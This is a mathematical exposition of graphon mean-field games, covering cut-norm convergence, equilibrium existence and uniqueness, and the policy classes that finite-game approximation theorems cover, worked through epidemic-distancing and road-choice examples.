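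The operator norm is between one and four times the cut norm, so convergence in the two norms is equivalent. When g takes only the values 0 and 1, the average error in the infected mass is at most twice the cut norm of W_N − W. For example, a cut norm of 0.01 limits that error to 0.02. When g is 1 for everyone, the same integral is the average error in the agents' degrees. *Graphons, cut norm and distance, couplings and rearrangements* (Janson, 2010) also bounds this error by the cut norm.

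This form makes the convergence of the coin-flip graph easy to understand. Suppose half of 10,000 agents are infected. The limit gives every agent an infected mass of 0.25. In the actual graph, an agent's infected mass is the number of heads in 5,000 coin flips divided by 10,000, which typically differs from 0.25 by about 0.0035. Each matrix entry still differs from its limit by ½, but the errors have different signs and nearly cancel when we add them along a row.

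The guarantee covers only the average agent. If the average error is 0.02, up to a tenth of the agents could have an error of 0.2. Changing all of one agent's links changes the cut norm by at most 2/N. Cui and Koeppl point out that a finite number of agents can therefore have arbitrary neighbourhoods however large N becomes, so an approximation theorem based on the cut norm has to leave out a small fraction of agents.

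Lacker and Soret need only a slightly weaker condition. The average error must vanish for each fixed function g, but the rate may depend on g.

### Sampling a graph from a graphon

We can also sample finite graphs from a graphon W. We give each of N agents an independent label αᵢ drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and link agents i and j with probability W(αᵢ, αⱼ), independently for each pair. With probability 1, the resulting graphs converge to W in cut distance as N grows. For convergence in cut norm, we also have to number the agents in order of their labels.

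Lacker and Soret describe a variant that gives the link between i and j the weight W(αᵢ, αⱼ) instead of drawing the link at random. These weighted graphs also converge in the L¹ norm, which confirms that the 0–1 matrix fails to converge in that norm only because its links are random.

The general guarantee on the speed of convergence is again very weak, because it has to cover very irregular graphons. Lovász's bound on the cut distance is 11/√(log N), which falls to 0.1 only when N has thousands of digits. The sorted labels are within about 1/√N of evenly spaced points, so if W changes gradually, they add an error of the same order as the coin flips.

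This construction requires independent links. Borgs and colleagues show why with a graph that grows by one agent at a time. Agent n picks a random number z from 1 to n and links to agents 1, …, z − 1. Two agents i < j are then linked with probability (j − i)/j, but the graphon with matching probabilities, |α − β| / max(α, β), is not the limit of these graphs. Three randomly chosen agents are all linked to one another with a probability that tends to 1/6, whereas this graphon gives 5/36. Two agents who arrive at almost the same time may pick very different values of z and so have very different numbers of links, and a function of arrival times averages these differences away. Borgs and colleagues find the correct limit by labelling each agent with two numbers, its arrival time and the share of earlier agents it linked to. The labels of two agents then determine whether they are linked. A label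 must therefore capture everything systematic about an agent's position in the network.

### Why the limiting neighbourhood is not random

In the limit game there is one agent for every label. Let μₜ^β be the state distribution of label β at time t, that is, the probability of each state for the agent at β. Cui and Koeppl define the neighbourhood state distribution of label α as

Gₜ^α = ∫ W(α, β) μₜ^β dβ,

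with the integral running over all labels from 0 to 1.

Two replacements lead from the finite game to this formula. The graphon W replaces the step graphon, which the cut norm justifies, and the probabilities μₜ^β replace the agents' random states, which the law of large numbers justifies. If the neighbours' states are independent, the variance of the infected mass around an agent is at most 1/(4N), because the mass is a sum of at most N terms, each with variance at most 1/(4N²). The standard deviation is then at most 0.05 for a hundred agents and 0.005 for ten thousand. The states in the game are not quite independent, because agents influence one another, but each influence is only of order 1/N and the fluctuations still vanish as N grows.

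As in an ordinary mean-field game, each agent can therefore plan against a known path, which here is Gₜ^α.

Giving each agent in a continuum an independent random state causes a technical problem, because the realised states are too irregular a function of the label to be integrated. The formula avoids this by integrating probabilities instead. Lacker and Soret avoid the continuum altogether by describing a single typical player with a random label. This has the minor limitation that their results hold for almost every label rather than every label.

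### Three graphons

Cui and Koeppl use three graphons as examples. The normalised degree of label α is ∫ W(α, β) dβ, the limit of an agent's degree divided by N.

The constant graphon W = p is the limit of Erdős–Rényi graphs with link probability p. Every label has degree p.

Uniform attachment starts with one agent. At step n a new agent arrives, and then every pair that is not yet linked gets a link with probability 1/n. Number the agents 0, 1, 2, … in order of arrival. Agents i < j are still unlinked after step n with probability

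j/(j + 1) · (j + 1)/(j + 2) ⋯ (n − 1)/n = j/n,

since all the other factors cancel. The probability of a link is thus 1 − max(i, j)/n, and Borgs and colleagues prove that the graphs converge to W = 1 − max(α, β). To find the degree, split the integral at α. Labels below α contribute α(1 − α) and labels above α contribute (1 − α)²/2, which add up to (1 − α²)/2. *Convergent Sequences of Dense Graphs I* gives the limit of the same process as min(α, β), which is the same graphon with the labels in reverse order.

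In ranked attachment, the agent who arrives at step n links to each earlier agent i with probability 1 − i/n, and then each unlinked pair gets a link with probability 2/n. The probability that i and j remain unlinked approaches ij/n², so the limit is W = 1 − αβ. The degree of label α is 1 − α/2.

The table applies these graphons to the epidemic game, where a susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8 times the infected mass. Half the agents are infected at every label, and p is ½.

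| Graphon | Degree of label α | Average degree | Infection risk at α = 0 | Infection risk at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 − max(α, β) | (1 − α²)/2 | ⅓ | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 − αβ | 1 − α/2 | ¾ | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The degree determines the risk here only because infection is equally common at every label. Under uniform attachment, label 0 has an infected mass of 0.375 if only the agents with labels below ½ are infected, but 0.125 if only the agents with labels above ½ are, although half the population is infected in both cases. The limit game therefore has to keep a separate state distribution for every label.

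### Sparse graphs all have the same limit

A step graphon is never negative, so no choice of S and T can contain more weight than the whole square. Its cut norm is therefore the total weight,

‖W_N‖□ = 2E/N²,

where E is the number of links. This is the average degree divided by N. If it tends to zero, the step graphons converge to W = 0, whatever the graphs look like.

For example, if everyone has 150 contacts, the cut norm is 0.15 in a population of a thousand and 0.00015 in a population of a million. The limit is still W = 0 if the average degree grows without bound, as long as it grows more slowly than N. *Ginzburg–Landau Functionals in the Large-Graph Limit* (2024) notes that most real-world graphs are sparse but often contain some vertices with very many links. A few such hubs do not change the limit. A star has only N − 1 links, so its limit is also W = 0, as it is for a ring or a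 tree.

When the graphon W is 0, the agents no longer affect one another. This is the correct limit for a finite game that divides by N, but it is useless if an agent's 150 contacts are supposed to matter. *An Lᵖ theory of sparse graph convergence I* (2014) keeps more of the structure by rescaling each graph by its density.

### A whole population at each vertex

Caines and Huang use graphons differently. Each of the M vertices in their finite graph holds a cluster of many agents, as a city might in a network of cities. An agent in cluster i responds to the average effect of its own cluster, and also to the network term

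(1/M) Σₗ gᵢₗ × (average effect of cluster l),

where gᵢₗ is a weight between 0 and 1. Both the number of clusters and the size of the smallest cluster go to infinity.

The network term then tends to an integral of g(α, β) against μₜ^β, as in Cui and Koeppl's game. But here μₜ^β gives the actual share of a large population at vertex β in each state, rather than the probability that a single agent is in that state, because the randomness averages out within each cluster before the network has any effect.

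An agent's own cluster also keeps its full influence as the network grows. With a thousand cities, the average over the agent's own city enters in full, while each other city has a weight of at most 1/1,000. If g = 0, the cities are isolated, and the agents in each city play an ordinary mean-field game among themselves. In the game with one agent per label, W = 0 removes all interaction, and W = 1 gives the ordinary mean-field game.

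Caines and Huang consider the cut norm inadequate for their analysis because it controls individual rows of the matrix too weakly. They require instead that

maxᵢ Σⱼ | gᵢⱼ/M − ∫ g(αᵢ, β) dβ | → 0,

where the integral runs over the labels of vertex j and αᵢ is the midpoint of the labels of vertex i. Coin-flip graphs fail this condition: each of the M terms is 1/(2M), so the sum is always ½. The weights between clusters must therefore approach the graphon entry by entry, at least on average along each row. In return, the condition covers the worst row as well as the typical one, and Caines and Huang can prove their approximation result for every agent.

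## What counts as an equilibrium of the limit game, and does one exist?

In the limit game, the agent at label α faces a known path of neighbourhood state distributions, G₀^α, G₁^α and so on, which depends on what the agents at all the other labels do. As in an ordinary mean-field game, an equilibrium is a prediction that comes true when everyone responds to it, but here the prediction and the response must cover every label.

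### Two maps

A policy profile π assigns each label α a Markovian policy π^α, and a population flow μ assigns each label a state distribution μₜ^α at each time t. Cui and Koeppl define an equilibrium using two maps between policy profiles and population flows.

The first map, Ψ, takes a policy profile to the flow that it generates. Every label starts from the distribution μ₀, and the forward equation gives each later step:

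μₜ₊₁^α(s′) = Σ μₜ^α(s) πₜ^α(a | s) P(s′ | s, a, Gₜ^α), with Gₜ^α = ∫ W(α, β) μₜ^β dβ.

The sum runs over the current states s and actions a. The integral couples the labels, because computing one label's next distribution requires the current distributions of all the labels it is linked to.

The second map, Φ, takes a flow to the set of policy profiles that are optimal against it. The flow determines Gₜ^α for every label and time, and the Bellman equation then runs backwards from Q_T^α = 0:

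Qₜ^α(s, a) = r(s, a, Gₜ^α) + Σ P(s′ | s, a, Gₜ^α) maxₐ′ Qₜ₊₁^α(s′, a′).

Here the sum runs over the next states s′, and Qₜ^α(s, a) is the best total reward that the agent at label α can still expect after taking action a in state s at time t. A policy that uses only actions with the highest Q-value is optimal. When the flow is fixed, each label's problem is separate from the others.

A graphon equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) such that π belongs to Φ(μ) and μ = Ψ(π). This means that each label's policy is optimal against the flow μ, and the policies together generate μ.

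Amini and colleagues point out that optimality restricts a policy only in states that the agent can reach. In Cui and Koeppl's investment game, every firm starts with quality 0 and gains at most one level per step, so what its policy prescribes for quality 5 at time 1 affects nobody's reward. The equilibrium policy is therefore not quite unique when some states are out of reach, but we can always choose actions in those states that solve the Bellman equation.

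### An epidemic in three steps

In Cui and Koeppl's epidemic game, half the agents at every label start infected, and infected agents recover with probability 0.2 per step. As before, a susceptible agent who socialises becomes infected with probability 0.8 times the infected mass, each step of infection costs 2 and each step of distancing costs 0.5. Their version lasts 50 steps, but we can solve a three-step version, with times 0, 1 and 2, by hand. Infected agents never distance in either version, because it would cost them 0.5 and gain them nothing.

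For the uniform attachment graphon, W = 1 − max(α, β), we can start with the guess that the infected mass never changes. Label α has degree (1 − α²)/2 and half its neighbours are infected, so its infected mass is m = (1 − α²)/4. Solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last step then gives the best response.

- **Time 2.** There is no future to protect, so nobody distances.
- **Time 1.** An agent who becomes infected now pays 2 at time 2. Socialising therefore costs 0.8m × 2 = 1.6m on average, and distancing costs 0.5. Distancing pays if m is above 0.3125. The largest infected mass is 0.25, at label 0, so again nobody distances.
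- **Time 0.** An agent who is infected at time 1 pays 2 then and, with probability 0.8, another 2 at time 2, which makes 3.6 on average. One who is still susceptible at time 1 expects to pay only 1.6m. Avoiding infection is therefore worth 3.6 − 1.6m, and distancing pays if 0.8m(3.6 − 1.6m) is above 0.5. This happens when m is above about 0.19, which is the case for labels below about 0.49.

Next, we run the forward equation with this policy. By time 1, a fifth of the infected agents have recovered, which leaves an infected share of 0.4 at every label. New infections occur only at labels from 0.49 up, where they add 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − α²)/4 = (1 − α²)/10. The infected share is therefore 0.4 up to label 0.49, where it jumps to about 0.48 and then falls back to 0.4 at label 1, whereas the guess implied 0.5 everywhere. At label 0, the infected mass at time 1 is 0.207 instead of 0.25, so the frozen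 guess was not an equilibrium.

We repeat the calculation with the corrected flow. The initial distribution determines the infected mass at time 0, so that stays the same. At time 1 there is less infection than we guessed, so a susceptible agent is better off then and has more to lose by becoming infected at time 0. Agents at slightly more labels therefore distance, and the cut-off rises to about 0.504. Further rounds do not change the first three decimals. At this cut-off, the policies are optimal given the flow and also produce it, so we have an equilibrium.

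The same method works for the other two graphons from the previous section. The table lists the labels at which susceptible agents distance themselves in the three-step equilibrium.

| Graphon | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | All | None | None |
| 1 − max(α, β) | Below 0.504 | None | None |
| 1 − αβ | All | Below 0.4375 | None |

In a longer game, people distance at lower levels of risk. If the infected mass is held fixed, the threshold is 0.3125 when one further step counts, about 0.19 with two and about 0.145 with three. With many steps left, it approaches 1/12, or about 0.083. An infected agent then loses 10 on average over an infection that lasts five steps on average. An agent on the borderline who stays healthy loses the equivalent of 0.5 per step, or 2.5 over the same period. Avoiding infection is therefore worth 7.5, and 0.8m × 7.5 equals 0.5 when m is 1/12. If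 the infected mass stayed fixed, agents with labels below about 0.82 would distance early in a long game. But their distancing reduces the infected mass over many steps, so the equilibrium has to be computed numerically.

### One agent per label, or one agent with a random label

The definition above places an agent at every label. This is close to the finite game, where agent i can use the policy of label i/N, but the agents' realised states are too irregular to integrate over the labels. Suppose the agent at each label flips its own fair coin. By the law of large numbers, we would expect heads at half the labels in every interval, however short. But by Lebesgue's density theorem, a measurable set fills nearly all or nearly none of a short enough interval around almost every label, so a set that fills half of every interval can't be measurable.

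Lacker and Soret describe two ways that earlier work gets around the problem. One is to use a Fubini extension, a construction that makes a continuum of independent random variables usable. The other is to work only with the probabilities μₜ^α, as Cui and Koeppl do. Even then, the policies must depend measurably on the label. If several actions are optimal, we cannot pick one arbitrarily for each label, because the resulting profile might be impossible to integrate.

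Lacker and Soret's own formulation has a single typical player, who draws a label U uniformly from [0, 1] at the start and keeps it while the state Xₜ changes over time. The policy may depend on the time, the label and the current state. The flow μₜ is now the joint distribution of U and Xₜ, and an equilibrium has the same two conditions as before: the policy maximises the player's expected reward against the flow, and μₜ is the joint distribution that results when the player uses that policy.

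The label thus becomes a part of the state that never changes, like the group number in a multi-population game. The graphon game becomes an ordinary mean-field game with state (U, Xₜ). Every player has the same reward function, which now takes the label as an argument. In continuous time, one forward equation for the distribution and one backward equation for the value replace a separate pair for every label. Cui and Koeppl use the discrete-time version to prove that an equilibrium exists and to apply learning algorithms.

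The typical player maximises an average over labels, so an equilibrium policy must be optimal at almost every label, but not necessarily at every one. If a set of labels of positive length had a better policy, the average could be higher. But a single label has length zero, so the agent there could follow a bad policy without changing the average. This is usually harmless in the limit game, because we can give the exceptional labels an optimal policy afterwards without changing any integral, as Cui and Koeppl do in their existence proof.

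The exceptions matter more when we return to the finite game. Its labels 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 also have total length zero, so a statement that holds for almost every label could fail at all of them. Amini and colleagues rule this out for policies that vary smoothly with the label. The most an agent could gain by deviating is then a continuous function of the label, and since it is zero at almost every label, it is zero at every label.

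Lacker and Soret also warn that the reformulation does little to simplify the analysis. If the graphon jumps, as it does between the blocks of a multi-population game, the reward is a discontinuous function of the extended state, and many standard theorems no longer apply. In the finite version of the reformulated game, agents interact through the weights W(α, β) of the limit, whereas agents in the original game interact through the links of an actual graph. Standard results on how well a mean-field game approximates a finite game therefore do not apply to the original game.

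### Existence

Three existence theorems cover different kinds of game.

| Theorem | Type of game | Condition on the graphon | What neighbours can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Koeppl | Discrete time, finitely many states and actions | Lipschitz continuous | Rewards and transitions |
| Lacker and Soret | Continuous time, continuous states | Non-negative and integrable | Rewards only |
| Amini and colleagues | Discrete time, finitely many states, a continuous range of actions | Continuous in the label, on average over the other labels | Rewards and transitions, through a single number |

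Cui and Koeppl also require the rewards and transitions to be Lipschitz continuous. The epidemic game meets all these conditions on each of the three graphons in the table of equilibria. Their theorem does not cover graphons with jumps, such as the limit of the threshold graphs or block graphons, although most of their other results allow blocks.

Lacker and Soret do not require the graphon to be continuous. They do require the rewards and the drift of the state to be bounded and continuous, and random noise to always act on the state in every direction. They also assume a convexity condition, which ensures that an agent can replace a mix of actions with a single action without losing reward. Their model does not cover the epidemic game, because neighbours change an agent's chance of infection, but Lacker and Soret expect their existence proof to extend easily to such interactions.

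Amini and colleagues' condition on the graphon lies between the other two. It allows the limit of the threshold graphs, since a small change in the label changes only a small part of its row, but it excludes block graphons. They also require the reward to be strongly concave in the action, by enough to outweigh any curvature the transitions add over the whole horizon. Each agent then has exactly one best action, which changes gradually with the aggregate. The epidemic game does not qualify because it has only two actions. It could qualify if agents chose a degree of distancing between 0 and 1, with a penalty that rises with its square.

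All three proofs look for a fixed point, but a best response may not change continuously with the population's behaviour. In the road game of the first section, everyone prefers road A if less than three quarters of the agents take it, and road B if more do. The best response therefore jumps from one road to the other at three quarters, which is where the equilibrium lies. Keeping all the best responses solves this problem. At three quarters, both roads are equally good, so every mixture of them is a best response, including the one that sends three quarters of the agents down road A.

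Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalizes this idea to maps that assign each point of a compact convex set a subset of that set, instead of a single point. If each assigned subset is non-empty and convex, and the map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own assigned subset. Lacker and Soret apply a version for infinite-dimensional spaces in four steps.

1. They collect all the flows that some policy can generate, including policies that randomise. These flows form a compact convex set.
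2. To each flow μ they assign the set of flows that the optimal policies against μ generate. The set is non-empty, because a continuous reward has a maximum on a compact set. It is convex, because an agent who randomises between two optimal policies still gets the highest possible reward.
3. They show that the map has a closed graph. If a sequence of flows converges and the responses to them converge too, the limiting response is optimal against the limiting flow, because the expected reward is continuous in both.
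4. The fixed point may come from a policy that uses extra randomness or the agent's past. They replace it with one that depends only on the time, the label and the current state, generates the same distribution at each time and earns at least as much.

The third step still holds when the graphon has jumps, because the label is uniformly distributed in every candidate flow. The population therefore cannot concentrate at a label where the graphon jumps.

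Cui and Koeppl give a shorter existence proof. They treat the label as part of the state and check the conditions of a theorem that Saldi, Başar and Raginsky published in 2018 for ordinary mean-field games. That theorem requires rewards and transitions to be continuous in the whole state, which now includes the label, and they use the Lipschitz graphon to meet this requirement.

Best responses are unique in the model of Amini and colleagues, so they can work with a single-valued map. They first solve for the actions and the aggregate together within each time step, because each depends on the other, and then apply Schauder's fixed-point theorem to the value functions and flows. The theorem requires the map's images to lie in a compact set, which they prove by showing that one bound limits how fast every image varies with the label. Jumps between the blocks of a graphon would violate that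 bound.

The existence of an equilibrium is easier to guarantee in the limit game than in the finite game. Cui and Koeppl note that a finite game may have no exact Nash equilibrium if its agents are restricted to Markovian policies.

### Uniqueness when agents avoid crowds

Existence theorems don't establish how many equilibria there are. A well-known condition for uniqueness is monotonicity, which Lasry and Lions introduced for ordinary mean-field games. Roughly, it means that a state or action becomes less attractive as more agents choose it. Suppose a monotone game in which drivers choose roads had two equilibria, and one road were busier in the first than in the second. To attract the extra drivers, that road would have to be more attractive in the first equilibrium, relative to the other roads, but the extra traffic makes it less attractive.

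Amini and colleagues turn this into a proof for graphon games in which neighbours affect the rewards but not the transitions. Let νₜ^α be the joint distribution of state and action at label α in one equilibrium, and Zₜ^α the aggregate that the agent there faces. Write ν′ and Z′ for the same objects in a second equilibrium. Each policy does at least as well as the other one in its own equilibrium. Adding these two inequalities and averaging over the labels gives

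Σₜ ∫ Σ [r(s, a, Zₜ^α) − r(s, a, Z′ₜ^α)] · [νₜ^α(s, a) − ν′ₜ^α(s, a)] dα ≥ 0,

where the inner sum runs over states and actions. (For a continuous range of actions, it becomes an integral.) The monotonicity condition requires the left-hand side to be negative whenever ν and ν′ differ, so they must be the same. The argument breaks down if neighbours affect the transitions, because the same policy would then generate different distributions in the two equilibria.

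On a network, agents' dislike of crowds does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose agents choose between two roads, A and B, and an agent's payoff is 1 minus the mass of neighbours on the same road. On the chessboard graph, two agents are linked exactly when one is odd-numbered and the other even-numbered. If all the odd agents take A and all the even agents take B, each agent meets no traffic and would meet a mass of ½ on the other road, so nobody wants to switch. Exchanging the roads gives a second equilibrium, and in a third, everybody chooses at random.

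Lacker and Soret's examples show what the graph has to satisfy. They use graphons that are positive semidefinite, which means that

∫∫ W(α, β) g(α) g(β) dα dβ ≥ 0

for every bounded function g of the labels. For the chessboard, let g be 1 for odd agents and −1 for even ones. The integral is then −½, so the condition fails. One of their examples is a reward equal to the squared difference between some feature of the agent's own state and the total of that feature in the neighbourhood. Such a reward for standing out is monotone on every positive semidefinite graphon.

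The uniform attachment graphon passes this test. The value 1 − max(α, β) is the length of the set of numbers t between 0 and 1 that exceed both labels, so the double integral equals

∫ (∫₀ᵗ g(α) dα)² dt,

which is never negative and is zero only if g is zero at almost every label. The game with two equal roads therefore has just one equilibrium on this graphon, in which almost every label chooses at random.

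The ranked attachment graphon 1 − αβ fails the condition, because the double integral is −1/16 when g is −1 for labels below ½ and 1 for labels above. With this graphon, the road game has several equilibria. In one, agents with labels below about 0.43 take B and the rest take A. The low-label agents are well connected and meet more traffic on A. High-label agents meet more on B because their links are relatively concentrated among the low labels.

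On the constant graphon ½, agents meet the same traffic in every equilibrium, but their policies can differ. All agents can choose between A and B at random, or those with labels below ½ can take A and the others B. In both cases every agent faces an even split and is indifferent between A and B. Uniqueness theorems rule out such ties with an extra condition. Amini and colleagues require the monotonicity inequality to be strict, as described above. Lacker and Soret require the optimal policy against each flow to be unique, and assume that an agent's action and its neighbours affect the reward through separate terms.

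### Uniqueness when feedback is weak

The equilibrium is also unique, even if agents don't avoid crowds, when the map from a flow to the flow produced by the population's optimal response is a contraction. This means that, for some fixed c below 1, the distance between any two flows shrinks to at most c times its original value when the map is applied to both. The map leaves equilibria unchanged, so two equilibria at distance d would satisfy d ≤ c·d, which is possible only if d = 0. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeatedly computing best responses and the flows they generate also converges to the equilibrium from any starting guess.

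Amini and colleagues give an explicit condition of this kind for their model that allows neighbours to affect the transitions. Their bound on c depends on how strongly the best action responds to the aggregate and to future values, how strongly actions and states feed into the aggregate, and how far values and flows shift in response. The bound also rises with the size of the graphon, ‖W‖₂ = (∫∫ W(α, β)² dα dβ)^½. ‖W‖₂ is about 0.41 for uniform attachment, 0.5 for the constant graphon ½ and 0.78 for ranked attachment, so the same game satisfies the condition more easily with uniform attachment than with ranked attachment.

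Laurière (2025) remarks in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity* that a contraction can be hard to ensure in many models. With finitely many actions, a tiny change in the flow can switch the best response from one action to another, and no factor c below 1 can bound the effect of that switch. The original road game has a unique equilibrium, but iterated best responses alternate forever between everyone on A and everyone on B.

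Neither uniqueness theorem applies to the epidemic game, where neighbours affect the transitions and agents have only two actions. The three-step version nevertheless has only one equilibrium on each of the three graphons, apart from what agents exactly at a cut-off choose. On the constant and ranked attachment graphons, the risk at time 0 is high enough that every susceptible agent should distance whatever the others do, and this determines the infected mass at time 1. On the uniform attachment graphon, the infected mass at time 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so nobody distances at that time, and only one cut-off at time 0 is consistent with the flow it generates.

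## What may an agent's policy depend on?

The equilibria of the limit game use Markovian policies, in which action probabilities depend only on the time step and the agent's current state. The epidemic game of Cui and Koeppl has 50 time steps and two states, so a policy is a table with 100 rows, one for each pair of time step and state. Each row needs only one number, because the probabilities of the two actions, socialising and distancing, add up to 1.

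A policy profile assigns one table to each label. An agent's label never changes, so it only determines which table the agent follows. On the uniform attachment graphon, an agent with label 0.1 has many links and follows a more cautious table than an agent with label 0.9.

An agent's policy does not depend on its neighbours' current states, its own earlier states and actions, or any sign that others have changed their policies. It also does not depend on how many links the agent actually has, so if chance gives an agent more links than its label predicts, its policy stays the same.

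A policy that used more information would need a much larger table. An agent that remembered all its own past states would need a row for each of about 2 × 10¹⁵ histories. An agent that saw the current states of a hundred agents would need about 10³⁰ rows for every time step.

The policy must, however, depend on time. In the three-step epidemic on the constant graphon, every susceptible agent distances at time 0 and none does at time 1, although their own state is the same at both times.

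### Why the limit game loses nothing

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, prove that an agent in an ordinary mean-field game can do as well with a Markovian policy as with any other. The proof relies only on the agent being able to treat the population path as known. In a graphon game, the agent at label α can treat the path Gₜ^α as known, so the same argument applies to each label separately.

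Let Vₜ(s) be the value that the Bellman equation gives for state s at time t. No policy can earn more than Vₜ(s) from time t onwards, however much the agent remembers or observes. The argument starts at the last step, where the reward depends on the agent's state, its action and the known G, so extra information cannot raise the reward above its maximum over actions.

Suppose the bound holds from time t + 1 onwards. At time t the agent takes some action a, however it chooses it. It receives r(s, a, Gₜ), moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, Gₜ), and earns at most Vₜ₊₁(s′) after that. By the Bellman equation, its expected total reward from time t is therefore at most Vₜ(s).

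A Markovian policy that always takes a maximising action reaches this bound. It need not depend on the agent's past or its neighbours' individual states, because neither affects the reward or the next state once the time, the agent's own state and its action are given.

Saldi and colleagues also show that Markovian policies can generate every population flow that policies with memory can. Suppose half of the susceptible agents have just recovered and the other half have never been infected, and that only the recovered agents distance while the others socialise. If every susceptible agent instead distances with probability ½, the same share distances, so the average reward and the next state distribution are unchanged. Repeating this replacement at every step removes memory from the policy.

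An equilibrium in Markovian policies is therefore a true Nash equilibrium of the limit game, since no agent could gain by switching to any other kind of policy.

### What an agent's past reveals in a finite game

With finitely many agents, the neighbourhood state distribution is random, and an agent's own past gives evidence about it. An example with two linked agents shows this. Each starts infected with probability ½. A susceptible agent who socialises with an infected neighbour becomes infected with probability 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, and infected agents recover with probability 0.2. The game has three steps, and each step of infection lowers an agent's payoff by 2. To keep the example short, let distancing lower the payoff by 0.3 and be possible only from time 1.

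Suppose an agent is susceptible at time 1. If it becomes infected then, it loses 2 at time 2, so socialising with an infected neighbour carries an expected loss of 0.8. The probability that the neighbour is infected depends on the agent's history.

| What the agent knows | Probability of this case | Chance that the neighbour is infected | Expected loss from socialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was infected at time 0 and recovered | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
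| It was susceptible at time 0 too | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Only that it is susceptible now | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.288 |

An agent who has just recovered was infectious at time 0. Its neighbour was either infected then and stayed infected with probability 0.8, or was susceptible and caught the disease from the agent with probability 0.4. These cases are equally likely, so the neighbour is infected at time 1 with probability 0.6. An agent who socialised at time 0 and stayed healthy has some evidence that its neighbour was healthy. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the neighbour was infected at time 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and a neighbour infected then is still infected at time 1 with probability 0.8.

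A Markovian policy has to treat both histories alike. Since 0.288 is less than 0.3, the best Markovian policy is to socialise. If both agents socialise, they are in an exact equilibrium among Markovian policies. But an agent with a memory would distance after recovering, which gains 0.18 in a tenth of cases, or 0.018 on average. An agent who could see its neighbour would distance whenever the neighbour was infected and gain 0.09 on average.

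The agent's own state thus does not contain everything it could know about its future. As Cui and Koeppl note, the finite game therefore has no dynamic programming principle on that state alone, so the best deviation is hard to compute.

In *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) examine what an agent must observe for dynamic programming to apply. In their finite game without a graph, the other agents act only on their current observations. An agent then generally faces a partially observed decision problem, because it cannot see everything that affects the future. The problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if the agent sees the distribution of the whole population and all the others use the same policy. If their policies differed, the next distribution would also depend on which agents were in which states, which the current distribution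 does not show.

On a graph, an agent who sees only its neighbourhood state distribution Gⁱ has a similar problem, even if everyone shares a policy. An infected neighbour connected to everyone adds the same mass to Gⁱ as one with no other contacts, although only the first will soon infect others around the agent.

### Why an exact equilibrium may be missing

A finite game may have no exact equilibrium if each agent's policy can depend only on its own current state, because the agent then cannot use its history.

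Suppose a fugitive spends each of two nights in town A or town B, and a detective searches one of the towns. The fugitive escapes only by spending both nights in the town that the detective does not search. A fugitive with a memory can choose a town by coin flip on the first night, stay there on the second, and escape with probability ½. A forgetful fugitive knows which night it is but not where they spent the first, so they must choose separately each night. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing A on the first and second night.

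No pair of policies is an equilibrium. If the detective is certain to search one town, the fugitive should always choose the other, and then the detective should search there instead. So the detective must randomise, which is optimal only if an arrest is equally likely in both towns. That requires pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q = 1, and the fugitive then escapes with probability pq, which is at most ¼. But the fugitive could escape with probability at least ½ by always choosing the town that the detective searches less often, so the fugitive's policy is not optimal.

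The same can happen in a graph game when a neighbour's state still reflects an action that the agent's own state no longer records. Nash's theorem would guarantee an equilibrium if each agent drew a complete deterministic table at random before the game and then kept to it. But keeping to the draw is a form of memory, which independent randomisation at each step cannot reproduce.

Giving agents more information can also restore the existence of equilibria. In 2016, Saldi and colleagues wrote that no general theory covered games in which each agent sees its own state and the distribution of the population. Yongacoglu and colleagues later proved that equilibria exist in their finite-state model when agents have this information, even if the agents' policies use no memory.

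Saldi and colleagues instead weaken the equilibrium condition. In their Markov–Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy only has to be the best among Markovian policies, and in the approximate version it may fall short of the best by up to ε. Cui and Koeppl's (ε, p)-equilibrium builds on the same idea and also exempts a fraction p of the agents.

### Which deviations a guarantee covers

Whether a limit equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game depends on the deviation class, the set of alternative policies that one agent may try while everyone else keeps theirs. A guarantee against one class also holds, with the same ε, for every class inside it, but not necessarily for a larger class. In the two-agent game, for example, the same profile has ε = 0 against Markovian deviations, 0.018 against deviations that also use the agent's own past, and 0.09 against deviations that use the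 neighbour's state.

The main approximation theorems for graphon games use different classes.

| Theorem | What the deviating agent may use | A deviation outside the class |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Koeppl | The time and its own state | Distancing only after a recent recovery |
| Caines and Huang | The time and all agents' current states, through a Lipschitz rule | An abrupt switch when the neighbours' average passes a threshold |
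| Lacker and Soret | The time and all agents' current states, through any measurable rule | None that would earn more |

The last entry holds even though Lacker and Soret give the deviating agent no memory. When all other agents use Markovian policies, the joint state of all N agents is a Markov process that the deviating agent controls. The backward argument from the limit game then applies to the joint state, so an agent who sees every current state gains nothing from remembering the past.

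The Lipschitz condition of Caines and Huang is a mild restriction, since a steep continuous policy can approximate one that switches abruptly. Cui and Koeppl test a much smaller class of policies, so their theorem does not by itself rule out that an agent could gain by watching its neighbours. The three theorems also differ in which agents they cover and in what neighbours can affect, so this alone does not make Cui and Koeppl's the weakest overall.

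In a large population, an agent gains little from observing its neighbours. In an epidemic game with two steps and the usual distancing cost of 0.5, socialising at time 0 costs a susceptible agent 1.6G on average, where G is the infected mass around it. An agent who cannot see G compares 1.6 times the mean of G with 0.5. An agent who sees G can choose differently when 1.6G and its mean fall on opposite sides of 0.5, which lowers the expected cost by at most 0.8 times the standard deviation of G. Because the initial states are independent, the earlier bound on that standard deviation applies, so the reduction is at most 0.04 for a hundred agents and 0.004 for ten thousand.

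An agent gains even less from remembering its past states. Suppose that each of N agents is linked to all the others, half are infected at the start and nobody distances at time 0. At time 1, an agent who has just recovered should expect an infected mass about 2/(3N) higher than an agent who has never been infected should expect. For a hundred agents the difference is about 0.007, and it changes the best action only if the threshold for distancing lies between the two expected values.

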